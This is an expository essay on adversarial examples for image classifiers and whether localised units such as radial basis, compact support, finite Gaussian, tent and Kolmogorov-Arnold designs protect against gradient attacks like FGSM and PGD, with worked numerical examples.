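# Localised activations and gradient-based adversarial examples: when they protect a network and how the protection is lost

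## Adversarial examples and the case for localised units

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen perturbation that makes a classifier get it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described such inputs for image-recognition networks in 2013, showing that changes too slight for a person to see can make a network mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly. Among the many defences proposed since, one family changes the network's units. An ordinary unit can respond strongly to inputs that resemble nothing in its training data, whereas a localised unit responds only within some region of its input and outputs zero, or nearly zero, everywhere else. Researchers hope that an adversarial example will fall outside the active region, so that the network outputs no class instead of the wrong one.

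The hope that localised units could protect a network is about as old as the study of adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported that radial basis function networks, an older design with localised units, lose most of their confidence when an attack makes them misclassify an input.

### From an input to a confidence

A classifier takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and returns one number per class. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and fall into ten classes. The network's last layer produces ten raw outputs z (also called logits), which can take any value. The softmax function then turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

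pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network's prediction is the class with the largest p, and that p is its confidence. The values of p depend only on the differences between raw outputs. If all ten raw outputs are zero, every class gets 0.1, the lowest confidence possible with ten classes. If nine are zero, the tenth has to reach about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) before its confidence passes one half. A network of localised units can therefore have low confidence even when some units are active, as long as no raw output is far above the rest.

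Training minimises a loss L(x, y), usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y for input x. An optimiser computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights and adjusts them to reduce it. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input instead, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel brightens.

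The size of a perturbation depends on how distance is measured. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the usual measures, two of which matter for localised units. The maximum-change distance is the largest change to any single pixel, and the perturbation size ε refers to this distance unless another is named. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared changes. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 on both measures. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a maximum change of 0.1 but a Euclidean distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Many localised units respond according to Euclidean distance from a centre, while most attacks on them limit the maximum change, so a perturbation with a tiny maximum change can still move the input a large Euclidean distance.

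Attackers also differ in their access to the target network. In a white-box attack, they have its weights and gradients. In a transferred attack, they compute the adversarial example on another network and try it on the target, which often works.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues traced the problem to the way ordinary units add up their inputs. Such a unit multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε can raise the sum the most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative, so every change raises the sum. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the sum rises by εmn. Larger images therefore allow a larger change in the sum, even if the limit on each pixel stays the same.

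Take a unit with 784 inputs whose weights all have size 0.05, and let ε be 0.1. The attack raises the unit's weighted sum by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically moving the sum by about 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14 if a coin toss decided each sign. Suppose the unit chooses between two classes with the logistic function, the two-class form of softmax, and the original sum is −2, which means 88% confidence in the first class. The attack brings the sum to 1.92, and the unit gives 87% to the other class, although no pixel has changed by more than a tenth of its range.

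The effect is slightly weaker on real images. Pixels have to stay between 0 and 1, and MNIST images are almost entirely black or white, so a step that would darken a black pixel does nothing. If half the steps have no effect for this reason, the sum rises by only 1.96 and the original class still scores slightly higher, though an ε of 0.11 is then enough to change the classification. Weights may also be smaller in units with more inputs. If their average size fell in proportion to 1/√n, the shift would still grow, but with √n rather than n.

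A deep network is not a single weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that its units are nevertheless close enough to linear for the same trick to work, since designers choose near-linear units because they are easy to train. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the signs of the weights with the signs of the loss gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attack computes one gradient and takes one step. It changes every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full ε and does not search for a smaller change that would also work. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a single-layer softmax classifier had an error rate of 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, a deeper model built from piecewise-linear units, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

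The linear account would also explain why attacks transfer. If networks trained on the same task learn roughly the same weights, perturbing inputs in a direction that causes errors in one network should cause errors in the others. Goodfellow and colleagues computed adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and tested them on a shallow softmax classifier. When both models misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

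*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the account's central assumption by working out which linear pieces of a network's function a straight line passes through. Read strictly, the assumption implies that an image and its FGSM version share one piece. In practice they lay on different pieces, and the FGSM direction crossed significantly more of them than a random direction did. This rules out the strict reading, but I don't think it rules out the looser one, because a function with many linear pieces can still be nearly linear if its slope changes only slightly from one piece to the next. Carlini and Wagner followed the path from an image to its adversarial example, for 1,000 test images each from MNIST and from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and found that the target class's raw output rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

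### Attacks that take many steps or search for the smallest change

Where the loss does bend within the allowed range, the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the far end of one long step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many short steps and computing a new gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

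xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the length of each short step, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the nearest allowed value. The attack can start from a random point within the allowed range and can be restarted any number of times. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. Their evidence came from conventional networks, some trained on attacked images. It does not necessarily apply to a network whose gradients vanish over much of its input, a condition known as gradient masking.

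The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation, usually measured by Euclidean distance, that makes the network predict a chosen wrong class. It minimises the squared distance plus a constant times any margin by which another class's raw output still exceeds that of the chosen class. The attack takes more computation than FGSM, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as generally more powerful and a stronger benchmark for defences.

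### Confidence far from the data

The attacks above work close to real images. Ordinary units also respond poorly to inputs far from them, and this is the fault that localised units most directly address. The most common ordinary unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its weighted sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Barbu and Mou (2021) point out in *The Compact Support Neural Network* that such a unit gives a large response across a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, however far from the training data.

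Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input x by a large enough factor α makes a ReLU network arbitrarily confident in one class. The network divides its input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region every raw output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As α grows, the input moves outward along a straight ray. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot return to one it has left, and because there are finitely many, it must eventually enter a region and stay there. From then on each raw output changes at a constant rate. The gap between the class with the highest rate and the others grows without limit, so the softmax confidence in that class approaches 1.

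If the gap between two classes' raw outputs widens by 0.5 for each unit of α, then, ignoring constants, it reaches 10 at α = 20, where the confidence is already 99.995%. Dividing the raw outputs by a fixed number before the softmax, a common remedy for overconfidence, only delays this rise in confidence. The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, and Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition.

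Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until the networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, and the theorem assumes an unbounded input space, which images do not have. But when the researchers forced the pixels back into the valid range, the networks still had more than 95% confidence on 98.7% of the noise images for MNIST and 99.9% for CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues had found a similar result in 2014 with a maxout network, which gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of 10,000 Gaussian noise samples.

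None of this is yet a result about adversarial examples. An image within ε of a real digit never gets far along the ray in Hein and colleagues' proof, and they call the two problems related but different. The linear account attributes both to units that keep responding in proportion to their input, but a shared cause doesn't prove that one cure would work for both.

### The argument in four premises

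The case for localised units as a defence against adversarial examples can be set out like this:

1. A localised network outputs zero away from its training data.
2. Adversarial examples lie away from the training data.
3. A zero output is a successful defence.
4. If gradient attacks fail against a localised network, few adversarial examples remain.

If the first three hold without exception, they imply robustness and no experiment is needed. The fourth allows a researcher to treat a low count of successful attacks as confirmation. No single work states the argument in quite this form, but its parts are easy to find.

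Barbu and Mou come closest to guaranteeing the premise about zero output, since their units output exactly zero beyond a certain radius. Grezes (2023), in *Finite Gaussian Neurons*, multiplies an ordinary unit's output by a bell-shaped factor that fades with distance, aiming to make no predictions in regions never observed during training. Rozsa and Boult (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, replace the ReLU with a function that rises to a peak and falls back to zero. They also prove that the usual activation functions have unbounded "open space risk", a measure of how much a unit responds beyond a set distance from every training sample.

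It is much less obvious that adversarial examples lie away from the data, because each one is constructed to be close to a real image. Rozsa and Boult reply that the relevant distance is to the class the network wrongly assigns. A 3 that the network now labels as an 8 may be close to the 3s, but it is far from the 8s. Hein and colleagues suggest instead that adversarial examples typically lie off the thin surface that contains natural images, though still close to it. The two explanations imply different requirements for localised units. If Rozsa and Boult are right, it may be enough for the units that raise the score for 8 to be inactive around the 3s. If the defence depends on adversarial examples leaving the surface, the active region must fit the data so closely that a step of size ε leads out of it, yet still include new handwriting, which also differs from every training image.

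Whether zero output works as a defence depends on what counts as a successful attack. Grezes counts an attack as successful only if it turns a correct label into an incorrect one and gives the wrong class a confidence above 0.5. An attack that drives all ten outputs to zero fails under this rule, because each digit then gets a confidence of 0.1. The rule makes sense if a doctor or a second sensor takes over when the network gives no answer, but less so if the attacker only wanted to prevent the right answer. Grezes warns that protection from out-of-domain predictions does not guarantee protection from adversarial attacks.

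Grezes follows the common practice of treating fewer successful attacks as a sign of a more robust network. But Carlini and Wagner point out that an attack can only put an upper bound on a network's robustness, and a weak attack may give a bound that is too loose to be useful. For example, defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks then found adversarial examples on distilled networks for every image they tried.

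## Localised units: what becomes zero, and where

A localised unit goes to zero "away from the training data", but what counts as "away" depends on the design. Some units respond to the distance between the input and a reference point. Others use the distance between feature vectors that earlier layers compute from the input. A tent goes to zero only when its weighted sum leaves an interval. Only the first kind sets a limit, in pixel values, beyond which the network must stop responding.

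An input of two numbers, x = (x₁, x₂), is enough to compare the designs. Every unit in this table outputs 1 at c = (1, 0), and the other columns give its output at other points.

| Unit | Formula in this example | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | max(0, x₁) | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Gaussian radial basis | exp(−‖x − c‖²) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.018 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
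| Compact support | max(0, 1 − ‖x − c‖²) | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Finite Gaussian | max(0, x₁) · exp(−‖x − c‖²) | 1 | 1.17 | 0.055 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Tent | max(0, 1 − abs(x₁ − 1)) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

In the last column, the tent gives the same response at (1, 10) as at c, even though the two points are ten units apart.

### Distance from a point in input space

The Gaussian radial basis unit is the oldest of these designs. It outputs exp(−γ‖x − c‖²), where c is the unit's centre and γ sets how quickly the response fades. The response never reaches zero exactly, so the useful question is how far an input must be before the remainder stops mattering. Hein and colleagues answered it for a network with one Gaussian unit on every training example. Let K be the number of classes and A the largest total difference between the coefficients that any two classes attach to the units. If the distance r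 from the input to the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kτ))

then every class probability is within τ of 1/K.

Suppose there are ten classes, A is 100 and the tolerance τ is 0.01. With γ = 1, every probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11 once the input is 2.6 away from all the training examples. With γ = 0.05, that distance grows to 11.8. No two MNIST images can be more than √784 = 28 apart, and an attacker who changed all pixels equally would have to change each by 0.42 to move an image by 11.8. Both networks satisfy the theorem, but with γ = 0.05 it guarantees near-equal probabilities only after the image has changed a great deal. A designer can't simply choose a large γ, because the network also has to respond to new handwritten digits, which lie some distance from every training image.

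Grezes's finite Gaussian neuron keeps the ordinary unit and multiplies its output by a Gaussian factor:

y = φ(ℓ) · exp(−‖x − c‖² / σ²)

Here ℓ is the weighted sum, φ is an ordinary activation function such as the ReLU, and σ is the width of the active region. The exponential shrinks faster than a ReLU can grow, so the product tends to zero in every direction. The output need not be largest at the centre. In the toy example it peaks at about 1.20 where x₁ is 1.37, because up to that point the ordinary part rises faster than the Gaussian part falls.

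With one σ per unit, the active region is roughly a ball. Grezes also describes a version with a separate width for every input, which stretches the ball into an ellipsoid. Another version uses a full matrix of widths, which can also tilt the ellipsoid. This matrix would need 784² = 614,656 entries for each unit connected to an MNIST image.

### Distance in a learned feature space

Hein and colleagues called it a very important open problem to obtain a guarantee like the one for Gaussian units in a class of neural networks. Barbu and Mou's compact support neuron, from 2021, comes close, and its zeros are exact. Leaving out an optional bias, which they usually set to zero, the unit computes

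f(x) = max(0, α(R − ‖x‖² − ‖w‖²) + 2w·x)

where w is the weight vector, R is a trainable number and α is a shape parameter between 0 and 1. At α = 0 only the term 2w·x remains, and the unit is an ordinary ReLU. At α = 1 the expression reduces to max(0, R − ‖x − w‖²), which is positive only within a distance √R of w. For values in between, completing the square shows that the active region is a ball with its centre at w/α and a squared radius of

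R + ‖w‖²(1/α² − 1)

For a weight vector of length 1 and R = 0.01, the radius is 9.95 at α = 0.1, 1.73 at α = 0.5, 0.76 at α = 0.8 and 0.1 at α = 1. Any α above zero gives bounded support, but the support can still be large. Barbu and Mou scale the unit's inputs so that a typical training example has a length of about 1, and a ball of radius 9.95 reaches far beyond such data.

The x in this formula is usually a vector of features computed from an image. In their experiments on photographs and digits, Barbu and Mou use a conventional convolutional network to compute the features, followed by a single compact support layer just before the output layer. The output is then guaranteed to be zero far from the training data in feature space, but this doesn't directly imply anything about distance between images.

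Suppose, for example, that the earlier layers output the difference between two neighbouring pixels, u = x₁ − x₂, as a simple edge detector does. The pairs (0.2, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.8) both give u = 0.1, so a compact support unit centred at 0.1 responds equally to both. If pixels had no upper limit, the pair (1000.1, 1000) would produce the same response. Conversely, if the earlier layers computed 50(x₁ − x₂), changing one pixel by 0.1 would move the feature by 5, which could take it out of the active region even though the image had barely changed. Barbu and Mou acknowledge that the network's support in the original image space is not compact and that confident errors remain possible.

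Their own measurements suggest the gap matters. They used the network's largest raw output as a score and reported the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. For networks trained on MNIST, the average AUROC over three unfamiliar collections rose from 0.989 with an ordinary network to 0.996 with the fully trained compact support version. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, it rose only from 0.865 to 0.879. On photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's AUROC was 0.899 and the compact support network's was 0.900. If house numbers reliably fell outside the active region, the compact support network's AUROC would be close to 1.

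The result is much clearer when the units act on the input without a feature extractor in between. On a toy problem with two interlocking half-moons of points in the plane, Barbu and Mou applied 128 compact support units to the coordinates and raised α to 1. The confidence was 0.5, the minimum for two classes, almost everywhere except near the training points. Barbu and Mou add that a bounded region in a feature space of 512 to 1,024 dimensions fills a tiny fraction of the volume, so an unfamiliar input is unlikely to land in it. That would hold if features were scattered at random, but the extractor learned to produce features near those of the training data, and it does so for any image it receives.

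### An interval of one weighted sum

Rozsa and Boult replace the ReLU with a tent function, max(0, δ − |z|), where z = w·x + b is the unit's weighted sum plus its bias. The output is δ when z is zero, falls linearly on both sides and is exactly zero once |z| reaches δ. The unit is therefore active only when z is between −δ and δ, an interval of length 2δ.

In input space, the same condition describes a slab, the region between two parallel flat boundaries 2δ/‖w‖ apart. For a unit with 784 weights of size 0.05, ‖w‖ is 1.4, and with δ = 1 the slab is 1.43 thick. The slab extends without limit in the 783 directions parallel to its boundaries. Brightening one pixel and darkening another with the same weight by the same amount leaves z unchanged, and if pixel values were unlimited, one could continue forever without changing the tent's output.

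A layer of tents has a non-zero output wherever at least one tent is active, so its active region is the union of the tents' slabs, and adding more tents does not necessarily make that region bounded. If 200 tents took their input directly from 784 pixels, there would also be at least 584 independent directions in which an input could move any distance without changing any weighted sum, and so without changing its classification.

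Rozsa and Boult's proof that tents have bounded open space risk applies to an activation function of one variable. They divide the tent by δ², which gives it an area of 1, and show that it then meets an existing definition of a function that fades away from known data. Over an unlimited input space, the corresponding integral would be infinite, because the slab where a tent unit is nonzero has infinite volume. They concede that a real ReLU network also has finite risk in practice, because its weights and inputs are finite, but they argue that tents give smaller outputs, since the δ values their networks learn are usually below 1, whereas a ReLU's output can become very large. This is a reasonable argument that responses inside the network are smaller, but it does not show that a network of tents outputs zero on images far from its training data, so the improved robustness that Rozsa and Boult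 report needs another explanation.

### How a zero passes through later layers

A network's output can still be nonzero when its first layer outputs all zeros. The weighted sum in the next layer is then just the bias, and every later layer also has a constant output. If nine output biases are 0 and the tenth is 3, the softmax gives the tenth class a probability of e³/(e³ + 9) ≈ 69% for every input that makes the preceding layer output all zeros.

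Grezes observed this in a small network trained on two classes of points in the plane. Far from the data, its output settled at 0.8. Later layers of finite Gaussian neurons did not fix this, because each neuron measures the distance between its own centre and its input, and an input of all zeros may well be near that centre.

Grezes's solution, the Gaussian gate, passes the information along separately. Each unit's Gaussian factor becomes

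g = max(G) · exp(−‖x − c‖² / σ²)

where x is now the output of the previous layer and G contains that layer's Gaussian factors. For the first layer, max(G) is set to 1. When every factor in one layer is close to zero, all the factors in the following layers are close to zero too, whatever the biases. Because the gate uses the maximum, though, a single wide unit can hold it open. If 63 units have factors near zero and one has a factor of 0.9, the next layer receives 0.9. The widest units in a layer therefore decide where the gate closes.

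Barbu and Mou avoid the problem more simply by giving the output layer no bias, so all-zero inputs produce all-zero outputs. This works because only one layer follows the compact support units. If a second compact support layer followed, a unit in it that received only zeros would output α(R − ‖w‖²), which is positive whenever its weight vector is shorter than √R. Tents are even less suited to passing on zeros, because a tent with no bias outputs its maximum, δ, when all its inputs are zero. Rozsa and Boult also rescale the weighted sum before each tent, which adds a constant shift. This shift may move the sum outside the interval, but nothing in the design ensures that it does.

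*Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) tests a gate on its own by adding one to trees of learned rules. The gate equals 1 within the range of training values at each branching point and fades to zero over a margin as wide as that range on either side. It acts only when the finished tree classifies an input, so the researchers could switch it on and off in the same tree. Across 30 datasets, mean accuracy was 82.00% without the gate and 81.99% with it. On seven datasets with inputs from outside the training range, the AUROC of a score based on how strongly the rules fired rose from 47.03%, no better than guessing, to 99.29% with the gate. The paper limits the claim to inputs outside the training range. A new class whose values fall inside that range can still pass through the gate.

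When ten zeros reach the softmax, every class gets a probability of 0.1. Ten outputs of 7 would give the same result, so a confidence of 0.1 shows only that the outputs are equal. This is a reason to look at the raw outputs, as Barbu and Mou do, when checking that they are all zero. Rejecting an input also requires a threshold, because a program that picks the largest of ten equal probabilities still returns a digit.

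### Why training starts with wide units

A unit that outputs zero usually also has a gradient of zero, so training does not change its parameters. In the finite Gaussian neuron, the derivatives with respect to the weights, the centre and σ all contain the Gaussian factor, which is exp(−9), or about 0.0001, at a distance of 3σ from the centre and about 10⁻¹¹ at 5σ. A unit that starts far from all the training data therefore stays where it is. Similarly, a tent's derivatives with respect to z and δ are both zero outside its interval, so it can neither move towards data outside the interval nor widen to include them.

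Barbu and Mou report that compact support units produce a loss with many local optima and flat regions between them. They found signs of the same difficulty in radial basis networks, which they trained for comparison. On CIFAR-10, the radial basis network misclassified 18.40% of test images, compared with 5.99% for an ordinary convolutional network. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the error rates were 50.23% and 26.18%. The radial basis network also had large errors on the training images, which suggests that the optimiser had got stuck rather than that the network had memorised its training set.

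All three designs deal with this by starting with wide units and narrowing them. Barbu and Mou first train an ordinary network (α = 0). They then freeze the feature extractor, normalise its output and raise α a little in each pass through the training data while adjusting the last two layers. Finally, they can train the whole network together for a few more passes. With this last step, the network misclassified 6.18% of CIFAR-10 test images and 24.46% of CIFAR-100 test images, so the compact support layer reduced accuracy little or not at all.

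In practice, Barbu and Mou stop raising α when the error on held-out images becomes too large. On the half-moons, errors fell as α rose and were close to zero at α = 1, but on real images they eventually increased. They attribute this increase to the many dimensions of the feature space, where all the training examples are far apart and a unit needs a large radius to cover any of them. The tightest support is therefore practical on the toy problem, but photographs require looser support.

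Grezes converts an existing network without retraining it. Each unit keeps its weights and is centred on the point closest to the origin where its weighted sum is zero. A search then increases σ until the network behaves as before on the data. Preserving the old behaviour in this way makes the Gaussian factor weak. If σ is large enough for a unit to keep 99% of its response at the farthest training example, then at k times that example's distance from the centre the factor is 0.99 to the power k², which is 96% at twice the distance and still 37% at ten times.

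Localising a converted network more tightly takes further training with a penalty λσ² in the loss, which favours smaller widths. For MNIST, Grezes used one pass with λ = 10⁻¹⁰ in one experiment and 100 passes with λ = 10 in another. Grezes also tested networks that recognise short words in one-second recordings. Given white noise within the numerical range of real recordings, the converted network produced the same spread of confidences as the original. The network retrained for one pass also made confident predictions, but the one retrained for 21 passes made essentially none. When Grezes expanded the range of the noise by 10⁶, all the finite Gaussian networks stopped making predictions, while the original was confident every time. The conversion had bounded the active region, but the boundary lay beyond the range of ordinary noise.

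Rozsa and Boult rely on batch normalisation for tents, which rescales each weighted sum to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over a batch of training examples. If the sums follow a bell curve, a starting width of δ = 1 leaves about 68% of them inside the interval from −1 to 1, enough for learning to begin. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, then shrinks δ during training.

### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

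The Kolmogorov-Arnold network is a harder case to classify, because it adds together local and global parts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, proposed it as an alternative to the standard network of fixed activation functions and trainable weights. Every connection has a trainable function of one variable, and each node simply adds up what arrives:

yⱼ = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ)

Each of these functions has the form

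φ(x) = w_b · x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) + w_s · Σₘ cₘBₘ(x)

The sum on the right is a spline. Its building blocks Bₘ are B-splines, which are smooth bumps made of polynomial pieces. Each bump is non-zero over only a few neighbouring grid intervals. Khalid, Freire and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* that with cubic pieces and a grid of 50 intervals, only four of the 53 bumps are non-zero at any given point.

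The other term is the sigmoid linear unit (SiLU), which Liu and colleagues call the basis function and later papers often call the base. It has no local region. It is almost exactly 10 at x = 10 and 100 at x = 100, though it fades on the negative side, to about −0.0005 at x = −10. The spline becomes zero in both directions. The grid usually has extra knots beyond each end, as *A Dynamic Framework for Grid Adaptation in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) describes, so the bumps extend past the main interval. For cubic splines on five equal intervals between −1 and 1, they are zero beyond ±2.2. A connection with w_b = 0.5 therefore outputs about 5 at x = 10, all of it from the base function.

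In *Convolutional Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Bodner, Tepsich and colleagues (2024) found that the outputs of one layer in image classifiers often left the default grid range of −1 to 1 before entering the next. They note that if most inputs fall outside the grid, the network is no different from an ordinary one with SiLU activations.

The base function is meant to make training easier, much like the wide starting units of the other designs. Liu and colleagues set the spline close to zero at the start, so nearly all of the unit's output comes from the base function. Khalid and colleagues likewise describe it as a globally defined component that facilitates training. It stays in place throughout training, whereas σ shrinks and α rises in the other designs. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), a mathematical study of how well such networks approximate functions, analyses networks made of splines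 alone and excludes the version with the base function. Its theorems therefore do not automatically apply to the networks that most people train.

Other common adjustments also make units less likely to output zero. Liu and colleagues move the grid during training to follow the values that reach it, and Bodner and colleagues extend it whenever a value falls outside. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes applying the tanh function after each hidden layer to keep values within the spline's range. Tanh squeezes every number into the interval from −1 to 1, so an extreme value of 100 arrives at the edge of the grid, where the bumps are still active. This helps the network use its splines, but it also lets extreme values produce a response instead of being zeroed out. Some variants are not exactly local. Khalid and colleagues list versions with Gaussian bumps,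 which never quite reach zero, and with sine and cosine waves, which do not fade at all.

Each spline depends on one input, so its active region in the full input space is a slab, like a tent's. Even without the base function, a first layer of splines is therefore certain to output zero only when every input is outside its grid. No valid image can meet this condition if the grid covers the valid pixel range from 0 to 1.

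Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, use the locality of the splines without expecting zeros. Training changes the coefficients of bumps near the training values and leaves the rest roughly as they were. The researchers therefore compare a trained network with an untrained copy that has the same starting values. If the two respond alike to an input, it has probably activated parts that training barely changed, and the detector marks it as unfamiliar.

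Each function has only one input, so the basic detector learns which values of each input are familiar but not which combinations are. Canevaro and colleagues demonstrate this failure on points arranged in an L. Suppose one arm runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the other from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The point (1, 1) is far from both arms, but the detector accepts it because each of its coordinates occurs in the training data. To fix this, they split the data into groups, train one network per group and accept an input only if at least one network classes it as familiar. Two groups were enough for the L. On image benchmarks the detector beat earlier methods on average, but its inputs were features from a separate pretrained network, so the familiar regions it learned were again regions of feature space.

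## How a single-step attack meets a localised network

Far from its centre, a localised unit hardly responds to changes in its input, so its gradient there is tiny. FGSM can still use a tiny gradient because it takes only the direction of its step from the gradient, not its size. Whether the attack succeeds depends on where the full step lands, which depends largely on how wide the units are compared with the distance between classes.

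### The gradient of a Gaussian unit

The squared distance from an input to a unit's centre is the sum of (xᵢ − cᵢ)² over all pixels. Applying the chain rule to h(x) = exp(−‖x − c‖²/σ²) therefore gives, for pixel i,

∂h/∂xᵢ = −(2/σ²)(xᵢ − cᵢ) · h(x)

At a distance r from the centre, the whole gradient has length (2r/σ²) · exp(−r²/σ²). It is zero at the centre, peaks at 0.86/σ when r is 0.71σ, and then falls quickly, to about 10⁻¹⁰/σ at 5σ.

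FGSM discards the gradient's length, so its step is as long at 5σ from the centre as at 0.71σ. It uses only the sign of each pixel's derivative, which depends on whether the pixel is above or below the centre's value. The attack moves every pixel by ε, away from the centre to lower the unit's output or towards it to raise the output.

Small changes to many pixels can move an image a long Euclidean distance, so together they can greatly change the output of a Gaussian unit too. Suppose σ is 5 and every pixel differs from the unit's centre by 0.126, which puts the image where the unit's response is steepest. Moving each pixel another 0.1 away lowers the output from 0.61 to 0.20. Going further can lower it by at most another 0.20, while the output of an ordinary unit would keep changing.

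In a network whose raw outputs are weighted sums of Gaussian units, the loss gradient combines the contributions of all the units:

∇ₓL = (2/σ²) Σⱼ bⱼ · hⱼ(x) · (cⱼ − x)

Here bⱼ is the rate at which the loss rises with unit j's output. The unit pulls the step towards its centre if bⱼ is positive, as it usually is for units that support a wrong class, and pushes the step away if bⱼ is negative. Either effect is proportional to the unit's current output, hⱼ(x), so units centred near x have the most influence. For a correctly classified image, these units mostly support the correct class, so the step leads away from that class but not necessarily towards another.

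### When the image does not move

FGSM leaves a pixel unchanged only if the derivative of the loss with respect to that pixel is exactly zero. A Gaussian never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, but computers commonly use 32-bit numbers, whose smallest positive value is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so exp(−104) rounds to zero. With σ = 1, a unit's output therefore rounds to zero when a black-and-white image differs from the unit's centre in at least 104 of its 784 pixels.

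This numerical underflow seldom stops the attack by itself, because a network that classifies an image correctly normally has at least one active unit, whose gradient is non-zero unless the image is exactly at the unit's centre. The same applies to compact support units and tents, except at the isolated points where their slope is undefined. Underflow in distant units removes only the part of the gradient that would move the image towards other classes.

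A saturated softmax can stop the attack completely. The loss gradient contains the difference between each class probability and its target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. If one raw output is far enough above the others, all these differences round to zero and FGSM returns the original image. Defensive distillation produces such outputs. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), FGSM with ε = 0.3 succeeded on 88.03% of MNIST images before distillation and on fewer than 1.5% after the strongest version of distillation. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to gradients that 32-bit arithmetic had rounded to zero, a case of gradient masking. For one common attack objective, they measured an average gradient of about one millionth around valid images, which is small but not zero, so FGSM would still take a full step.

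### Two classes on a line

A single attack step on a correctly classified input can have four outcomes: the input doesn't move, it moves but keeps its correct label, it moves and the network rejects it, or it moves and the network misclassifies it. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the first outcome from the second.

A small example shows how the outcome depends on the width of the units. The input is a single number x. Class A's unit is centred at 0 and class B's unit is centred at 3. Each unit outputs exp(−(x − c)²/σ²), where c is its centre and σ sets its width. The network assigns the input to the class with the larger output, but rejects it if both outputs are below 0.1.

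The attack starts at x = 0. Class A's unit has no gradient at its own centre, so class B's unit alone determines the direction, and the step goes towards B. If the two outputs pass through a softmax, the loss gradient is about 0.000002 with σ = 0.8 and 0.085 with σ = 3. FGSM takes the same step in both cases because it uses only the sign of the gradient.

| Width σ | Step | Output for A | Output for B | Outcome |
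|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 (start) | 1 | 0.0000008 | correct |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.210 | 0.002 | correct |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.030 | 0.030 | rejected |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.0005 | 0.368 | wrong class |
| 3 | 0 (start) | 1 | 0.368 | correct |
| 3 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.641 | correct |
| 3 | 2 | 0.641 | 0.895 | wrong class |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0008 | 0.062 | rejected |

A unit's output falls below 0.1 at a distance of 1.52σ from its centre. With σ = 0.8, this leaves a gap between x = 1.21 and x = 1.79 in which neither unit's output reaches 0.1. Class B's region runs from 1.79 to 4.21, and the network rejects everything above 4.21. With σ = 3, the two active regions overlap, so the label changes from A to B at x = 1.5, and rejection begins only at 7.55.

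The ratio of unit width σ to the distance between the class centres determines whether small or large steps cause misclassification. When the ratio is below about a third, a gap separates the classes. The narrow network has a ratio of 0.27, so a step that just leaves class A's region leads to rejection, and a larger one is needed to reach class B. In the wide network the ratio is 1, so a step that just leaves class A's region causes misclassification, and only a very large one leads to rejection.

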